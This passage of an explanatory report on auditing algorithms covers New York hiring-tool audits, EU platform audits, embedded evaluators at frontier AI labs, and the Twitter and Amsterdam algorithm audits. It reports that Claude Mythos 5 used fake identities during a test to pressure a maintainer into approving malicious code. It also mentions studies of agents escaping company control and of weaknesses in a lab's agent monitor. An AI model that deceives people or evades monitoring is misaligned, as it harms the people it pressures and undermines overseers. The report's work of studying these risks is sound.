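Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio under 0.8. The auditors were evidently willing to report some unfavourable figures, but many of the audits had serious weaknesses.

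The most common problem was missing data, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, but 50 other applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

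Some auditors used artificial data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. One generated random scores for imaginary applicants, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Readers can learn little from either audit about how a tool treats real people. A third auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

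Reports from 2023 and 2024 could be compared in 13 cases, and in almost all of them the employer used the same auditor both times. Employers may have been keeping lenient auditors, or they may have found it convenient to rehire someone who knew the tool.

The city did little to check the audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a later investigation by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department had found one case of non-compliance in its review of 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible cases.

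The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants also rarely know whether the law covers the software that rejected them. The department has agreed to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The Comptroller's review resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it checked published documents rather than recalculating impact ratios from applicants' records.

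### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. As *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes, the requirement has applied since 2024. When the law was still a proposal, Raji and colleagues objected that it let platforms choose and pay auditors whom it called independent. The final law kept this arrangement but added restrictions:

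- The fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12.
- The same auditor can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.

A platform must give its auditors the data and access to premises that they need. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't. It must also publish the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the full report.

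These rules are stronger than New York's in several ways. The Commission designates the platforms that the law covers, so a platform can't decide that the law doesn't apply to it. A platform also can't hide a bad result from the regulator. But an auditor could still earn fees from the same platform for a decade, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports.

The audit's scope may cause more trouble, because it has to cover a platform's main duties under the Act, including its handling of broad risks to society. Raji and colleagues warn that no single auditor can examine all of a very large platform, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. If they rely on the platform's staff for advice, the platform regains some of the control that the law took away. The Commission could guard against this by using its investigative powers to recheck parts of a random sample of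 audits.

### Audit-washing

The value of an honest audit also depends on how the company describes it. Critics accused HireVue of audit-washing when it used a review of one hiring test to promote its assessments in general. Gerchick and colleagues found a similar problem in New York, where one vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently did not say how many applicants were in each group.

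A company can do this even if it didn't hire the auditor. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy for all demographic groups under a test method developed by the ACLU. Even if the claim was true, it did not address whether the company had the right to collect the photographs in its database, which was the subject of several legal actions.

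Auditors can also make a tool look fair by choosing data or model versions that give favourable figures. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking". Committing to the data and calculations before the audit would make this practice harder.

### Proposed remedies

Companies could pay into a pooled fund, which a public body would use to select and pay the auditors. This would deal with the conflict of interest most directly, because auditors would have less reason to please the companies. But the public body would have to be competent. New York's enforcement agency found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17, so it might not be good at choosing auditors either. Cost is another obstacle. The fee in the Gujarat trial was equivalent to about $900 per audit, while pymetrics paid more than $100,000.

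Accreditation would set minimum standards for auditors' training and conduct. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. The risk of losing accreditation also gives auditors a reason to be careful. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approves a supplier later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning.

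But accreditation isn't enough on its own, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified. It could also shut out the journalists and community groups who have carried out many of the most revealing audits. Raji and colleagues therefore want accreditation to be open to them as well as to academics and professional firms.

Companies could also keep hiring their own auditors while a public body inspects the auditors' work. The United States adopted this approach for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that the inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. Public inspection may be the most practical first step for AI, because it needs no new system for assigning auditors and includes rechecks like those in the Gujarat reform.

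Disclosing the audit's terms would help readers judge the result. A report could state who chose the auditor, the fee, any other business between the auditor and the provider, the questions they agreed to leave out, and whether the provider had the right to redact the report. The pymetrics contract shows that a company can publish such terms without revealing trade secrets. Control over publication has been disputed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

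Audit results also need protection. Gerchick and colleagues propose a permanent public archive run by the enforcement agency, because they found that companies or auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Raji and colleagues suggest a register of all audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. This would prevent companies from publishing only their favorable audits.

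A register would still miss companies that claim they don't need an audit. In New York, an employer could stay off it by deciding that its hiring software doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered. The city could instead require employers to register every automated hiring tool they use and give a reason for any exemption they claim, which an inspector could check.

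## Evaluators working inside frontier AI companies

In 2026 a few outside evaluators began working inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. Their work is a form of cooperative audit because the company has to agree to their presence. It raises the same questions about pay, scope and publication as the pymetrics audit did, but the stakes are higher. A leaked training method could be very valuable to a competitor, and a dangerous model could hurt people who have never used the company's products.

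### Why evaluate from the inside

Evaluators who test a finished model typically get it around the time of release, send it prompts and judge the answers. They can learn what one version does in the situations they thought to test, but they learn little about how the company trained the model, why managers considered it safe, or how the company uses stronger models it hasn't released.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects evaluators inside the company to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. The evaluators could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for problems it has overlooked, and report incidents.

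In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run outside the companies' control. This risk can arise before a company releases anything, and nobody could investigate it through a public chatbot.

An evaluator who spends months working inside a company may come to share its staff's assumptions. Supplier inspectors went easier on firms they already knew, and an embedded evaluator gets to know the company far better than those inspectors knew the firms.

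### The arrangements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

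Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company also says that pooled or government funding would be better. It therefore accepts the main criticism of the arrangement, but points out that nobody has yet settled on another way to fund the work.

Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, because Accenture knows how companies use the technology. But this work also gives Accenture a reason to avoid findings that might discourage its other clients from using AI.

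Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also set conditions for independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

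METR meets the financial condition more clearly than Accenture does. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture as a whole could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the loss might be much harder for Faculty's new evaluation business to survive.

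| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 18 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| **Kind of organisation** | consulting company | nonprofit |
| **Payment from Anthropic** | yes | none for the November assessment, apart from free use of models |
| **Publication** | no agreed standard for reporting at the time of the announcement | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |

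Some people object to an evaluator even if the company doesn't pay it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded and staffed much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator with a strong view about AI may look harder for evidence that supports it. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

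### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best example of what such access can produce. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI was helping the company build better AI faster. If so, each generation of models could arrive sooner after the last, leaving less time to make it safe.

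Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI, and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. Anthropic also showed METR its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

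METR's access was more limited than the phrase "employee-like access" might suggest. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The assessment was already nine weeks old when Anthropic announced the new access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as benchmark questions with clear answers. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

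The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
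| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is valid only if METR's main method is right. With some other methods, most of the acceleration disappears. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models already answer so many questions correctly that their scores hardly differ.

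METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company described "signs of life".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Data on unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. It also raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had given in the technical document for an earlier model, to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, so the data was mainly useful as evidence against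 a single lucky jump.

News coverage left out much of this caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was about scores on well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely those scores reflect what models can do in ordinary work.

### What Anthropic had told the public

In August, Anthropic had published its own answer to nearly the same question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

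This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its current research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the current pace of improvement with the pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of any change.

As a rough illustration, suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 10 points, the models would gain 12 points a year without it. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (20 ÷ 12). On that reading, METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's "not yet".

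The more serious criticism comes from the private version of Anthropic's August report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

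METR is right. A reader told that a figure is below two could reasonably imagine 1.3 and conclude that the company was further from a doubling than it was. The public statement may have been accurate, but an outsider had no way to find out how close the figure was to two.

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed.

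The second document is the clearer example of an audit because it checks a company's stated claim. The acceleration assessment estimates a quantity, and readers still have to decide what figure would be worrying.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in a review of the company's February report. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. That judgment would have been hard to express as a simple pass or fail.

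### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

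METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the following year. Its conclusion depends heavily on this finding, but readers can't check which obstacles it considered, such as shortages of computing power or experiments that take a fixed time to run, or why it dismissed them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a different evaluator might have read it differently.

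Earlier METR projects had lost much less to redaction:

| Project in 2026 | Subject | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies (February to March) | AI agents running outside a company's control | none important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's August report (20 October) | misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | no redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic (5 November) | AI's effect on the pace of AI research | most of the most informative evidence removed |

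This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic became more secretive. The October review relied only on a report the company had written, while the November assessment drew on the data a competitor would most want. Evaluators will probably face more redactions as their access improves, at least when they ask how a company makes its models better.

METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. There is some reason to trust it, since it took no money from Anthropic, published estimates that weaken its own headline result, and criticised the company's public wording. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have settled on the result beforehand.

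METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Unpaid evaluators can still hope to be hired, and frontier companies recruit from the small group of people qualified to evaluate them.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It may fear losing the data it needs to do this work at all, whereas a financial auditor may fear losing a fee.

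Cotra had questioned this reliance on trust before the assessment came out, in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" claims about losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. She also argued that if evaluators keep their evidence private, other researchers can't find mistakes in it or use it to develop better methods.

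Her argument applies strongly to METR's assessment, because METR had to use its own judgement to combine conflicting measurements. Other experts need to see that kind of work, whereas an outsider can accept a secret reading from an instrument that everyone agrees works. One remedy that would protect trade secrets is to let a second evaluator examine the unredacted evidence and publish a separate conclusion. Mowshowitz favours a more forceful remedy, a US congressional subpoena to Anthropic for the full report.

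### The dispute over publication rights

The terms of METR's assessment followed weeks of argument about how freely evaluators should be able to publish. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

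The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One source described two measures under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators at work, or barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Security is a reasonable concern when evaluators work inside AI companies, because an evaluator who holds secrets from several companies would be an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

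But both measures would damage the evaluation. Employees may speak less openly about safety problems if a colleague is listening. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare companies. METR's pilot, for example, covered four companies in a single month.

Reuters' sources said that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies:

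- Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked.
- OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

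Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of a review that METR published a week later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic did not veto publication or ask for any redactions, and METR made only minor changes and kept its conclusions. The evaluators had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new policy, and expected different terms in future.

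A veto can affect an evaluator even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows that a harsh report might not be published. The November terms were therefore an improvement. Anthropic could still withhold evidence, but METR could publish its conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing. Evaluators can disclose redactions without revealing trade secrets, and any contract for an embedded evaluation should give them the right to do so.

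Accenture may be one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic can approve, because it had no published history of evaluating Anthropic's models when the two companies announced their partnership. If so, Accenture, which Anthropic pays, has less freedom to publish than the evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay.

### Companies can refuse access

A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also stop them from investigating particular questions. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a bad result. But the public lost the chance to learn whether Anthropic's use of computing power matches its emphasis on safety, and METR could only disclose the change.

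Governments can be in the same position. Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly withheld models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation. The institute has expert staff and no commercial interest in the result, but it can't order a company to hand over a model.

A refusal over one model doesn't end the relationship. The institute has tested other models from both companies, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during an institute test the model had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A refusal matters because nobody can know whether a model the institute didn't test would have behaved similarly.

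Voluntary access is better than none, and a company may be less willing to admit evaluators if it expects embarrassing results to become public. Some evaluators may therefore accept a narrow scope or heavy redactions. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove that pressure. Without one, the public will learn most about the companies that cooperate.

### How much assurance METR's work provides

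Readers need some way to tell a two-week test from a long investigation, since companies can describe both as independent evaluations. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, with limited access. It resembles the outside testing that leading companies already arrange.
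- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. Auditors also consider risks across the company, beyond those of a single model.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are increasingly hard for a dishonest company to deceive. At the top, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, with enough certainty to support an international treaty.

METR's assessment went well beyond Level 1. METR saw internal data on training and interviewed staff, while outside auditors in early 2024 usually got only black-box access. The assessment can fairly be placed between Level 1 and Level 2, because its access came close to Level 2 but it covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole and relied heavily on figures Anthropic had produced.

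It was far from Level 4. METR left after eleven weeks, and without unrestricted access it could not rule out that there was important data it had not seen. Another project shows why continuous verification matters. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, which an evaluator still inside the company could have done by repeating the tests.

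The scale describes how sure the auditor can be, but redactions may leave readers much less sure. Two audits at the same level could differ greatly in how much the public can check, so companies should report the extent of the redactions alongside the assurance level.

### The White House Accord

Other companies may follow Anthropic in bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic and others have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

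Those words leave the most important terms open: what makes an evaluator independent, how much access it must have, who pays it, and whether the company can block its report. One signatory could give a nonprofit access to its training data for months, another could hire a consultancy for two weeks of black-box tests, and both could say they had kept their promise.

Anthropic conceded in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If the signatories published their contracts, as the pymetrics auditors did, outsiders could compare the companies' terms and press them to improve weak ones.

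### The role of affected people

By the definitions used for other audits, the arrangements that Anthropic has announced with Accenture and METR are cooperative but not participatory, because affected people have no formal role in them. Anthropic and the evaluators agree on the questions, and experts analyse the evidence. The employees whom METR interviewed supplied information but did not set the aims.

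Involving the public in these evaluations is difficult for practical reasons. A frontier model may affect almost everyone, so no small group can speak for all those affected. Companies would hesitate to show training secrets to members of the public, few of whom could interpret them. The patients and teachers in the PHAWM workshops needed help measuring the effects of even much simpler systems.

But some decisions don't require technical knowledge or secrets, such as which risks evaluators should examine first, how much acceleration is too much, and what a company should do once it crosses a threshold. At present the company sets the threshold and the evaluator judges whether the company has crossed it. A panel of members of the public could help set thresholds in advance, or choose one question that every embedded evaluator must answer. Such a panel might well have asked how Anthropic divides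 its computing power between capability and safety, the check that the company dropped.

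## What different audits of the same system found

Members of the public might ask an AI company different questions than an embedded evaluator would. It is harder to establish whether different auditors also find different faults. Counting how many published audits of each type reported harm would be misleading because the types differ in which systems they cover and which results go unpublished.

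### Why counting harmful findings misleads

Providers who volunteer for an audit usually expect to do well, while outsiders tend to pick systems they already suspect. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier journalism on welfare algorithms, including the newsroom's own, covered the worst cases. Amsterdam was confident that its welfare model was fair, and immediately gave the reporters everything they requested about it.

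Audit results are also published unevenly. A journalist has little to write about if an audit finds no problems, and a company may keep a bad result private, or even a good one. Twitter tested its image-cropping software for bias before introducing it in 2018 and found none, but it published nothing about the test until users complained, as it admitted in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020).

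Suppose cooperative auditors examine 100 systems volunteered by their providers, and adversarial auditors examine 100 systems suspected of faults. The auditors are equally skilled, and both groups find 80% of serious faults and raise no false alarms. Serious faults exist in 20 of the volunteered systems and 60 of the suspected ones. Providers keep half of the bad results from cooperative audits private, and adversarial auditors write up only a quarter of their clean results.

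| | Cooperative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a serious fault | 20 | 60 |
| Faults found | 16 | 48 |
| Published audits that report a fault | 8 | 48 |
| Published audits that report none | 84 | 13 |
| Share of published audits that report a fault | 9% | 79% |

In this example, adversarial auditors were not nine times better at finding faults and did not exaggerate, though a reader of the published audits might conclude either. To correct a real count, a researcher would need to know how many audits went unpublished and how many faults the auditors missed.

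We can learn more by looking at one system that several people have examined in different ways. Two good examples are Twitter's image cropper and Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications.

### Users test Twitter's cropper

Twitter's cropper chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. A model trained on records of where people looked in pictures scored each point in a new photograph by how likely it was to attract the eye. The software then cropped around the highest-scoring point.

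In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two halves of the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Shen and colleagues describe how this everyday audit grew quickly. One user put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, so users swapped the men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

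These tests ruled out some simple explanations, but most used only a few pictures. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of portraits on a plain white background. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that the cropper favoured Black faces in this experiment.

Users also didn't pursue every problem they noticed. In January 2019, someone pointed out that a preview of two men and two women cut off the women's heads but not the men's. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues could not explain why the later complaint about race attracted so much more attention.

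### Twitter measures the gaps

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, collected photographs of celebrities labelled by race and gender. For each combination of groups, they put random pairs side by side 10,000 times. An unbiased cropper would select each group about half the time.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the cropper chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. The result for race supported the users' main complaint, but the result for gender went against some users' reports that the cropper preferred men.

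Twitter described the gender result as an 8% difference from parity, but it looks larger by the measures common in hiring audits. If women win 58% of the comparisons and men 42%, the selection-rate gap is 16 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.72.

Twitter's test before launch used only 200 pairs per comparison, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. If the cropper chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the bias. The clean result was therefore weak evidence that the cropper was fair, even if Twitter ran the test honestly.

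Yee and colleagues also looked for causes. When they had the model score each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. The racial gap therefore depended partly on how the two photographs looked together. One possible explanation is that lighter skin stands out more against the dark backgrounds that most of the photographs had, but the researchers called this speculative. They did not check whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

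Another cause was the rule of always choosing the highest-scoring point. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, the model barely distinguishes between them, yet the software shows the first face every time anyone posts the picture. Outsiders could see that the software always chose the same person, but they needed the scores to know how small the difference was.

### An outside team gets different numbers

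In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane used Twitter's published code to test the same cropper on other pictures. They copied the long format of the Obama and McConnell image and used portraits with consistent lighting and expressions. They tested 500 pairs for each combination of groups.

| Share of pairs in which the cropper chose the first group | Twitter's study | Prabhu and colleagues |
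|---|---|---|
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White women over Black men | 64% | 90% |

The samples were large enough that chance can't explain these differences. Prabhu and colleagues found that they could radically change the results by altering the background, the lighting or the shape of the image, and warned that someone could make such changes to support almost any story. Their portraits came from the same collection as those in the user's 92 trials, which had favoured Black faces. Each percentage therefore describes how the cropper treated a particular set of pictures, and no single one can describe its racial bias.

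The two teams also got different results for how often the cropper focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and the software cropped away from the head in at most three photographs per group. Prabhu and colleagues noticed that many of the examples users had posted came from red-carpet events, so they collected 336 full-length photographs of women at such events. The cropper focused on the body in 138 of them (41%). On the same photographs, Google's cropping software cut off part of the face in three, and Apple's model always focused on the face.

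These results are compatible. Both teams found that many of the bad crops happened because the software focused on writing or logos, and red-carpet backdrops are covered in logos. Twitter's random sample gave a better idea of how often the problem affected celebrity photographs in general, but it did not show that the failure was common in red-carpet photographs. The outside team found this by following up users' complaints.

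### The bounty adds new groups

In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Yee said that Twitter's paper was "pretty limited in scope" and had reduced race to Black and white. Twitter therefore offered prizes of $500 to $3,500 to people who found other harms between 30 July and 6 August 2021. It received about 32 entries.

- Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won first prize. He altered portraits with AI and found that the cropper preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.
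- Halt AI found that the cropper tended to cut out older people and people with disabilities, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*.
- Roya Pakzad, a researcher, tested memes in two languages and found that the cropper favoured Latin script over Arabic.
- Another entrant explored emoji and found a preference for lighter skin tones, which 9to5Mac reports won the prize for the most innovative entry.

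Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021) describes another entry, which found that the cropper removed people wearing turbans, yarmulkes or hijabs.

Twitter had tested none of these characteristics in its study. Kulynych's method was also better in one respect, because he compared versions of the same face, while Twitter compared photographs of different people.

The winners mostly had research skills, so the bounty is better evidence of what skilled outsiders can find with the code than of what people without such skills would find. The scoring may also have discouraged some entries. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League objected that entries earned extra points for harms that affected more people, which made it less worthwhile to study small groups such as trans people. Twitter's team partly made up for this by adding honourable mentions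 for important findings that had not scored well.

### Amsterdam tests and corrects Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. A flagged applicant might have to hand over bank statements or receive an unannounced home visit. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials hoped the model would flag fewer people and choose them more accurately.

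The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous claims. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in each group, but the first version didn't. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

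The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite pattern, with Dutch citizens and women more likely to face a needless investigation. An outsider could hardly have made this comparison without the city's records. The comparison matters because an algorithm's bias is not enough reason on its own to reject it if the alternative is also biased.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and more weight to cases in which such a person had made none. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

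### The live pilot

The correction did not hold up when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November.

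Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for flagging applications too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This could explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction.

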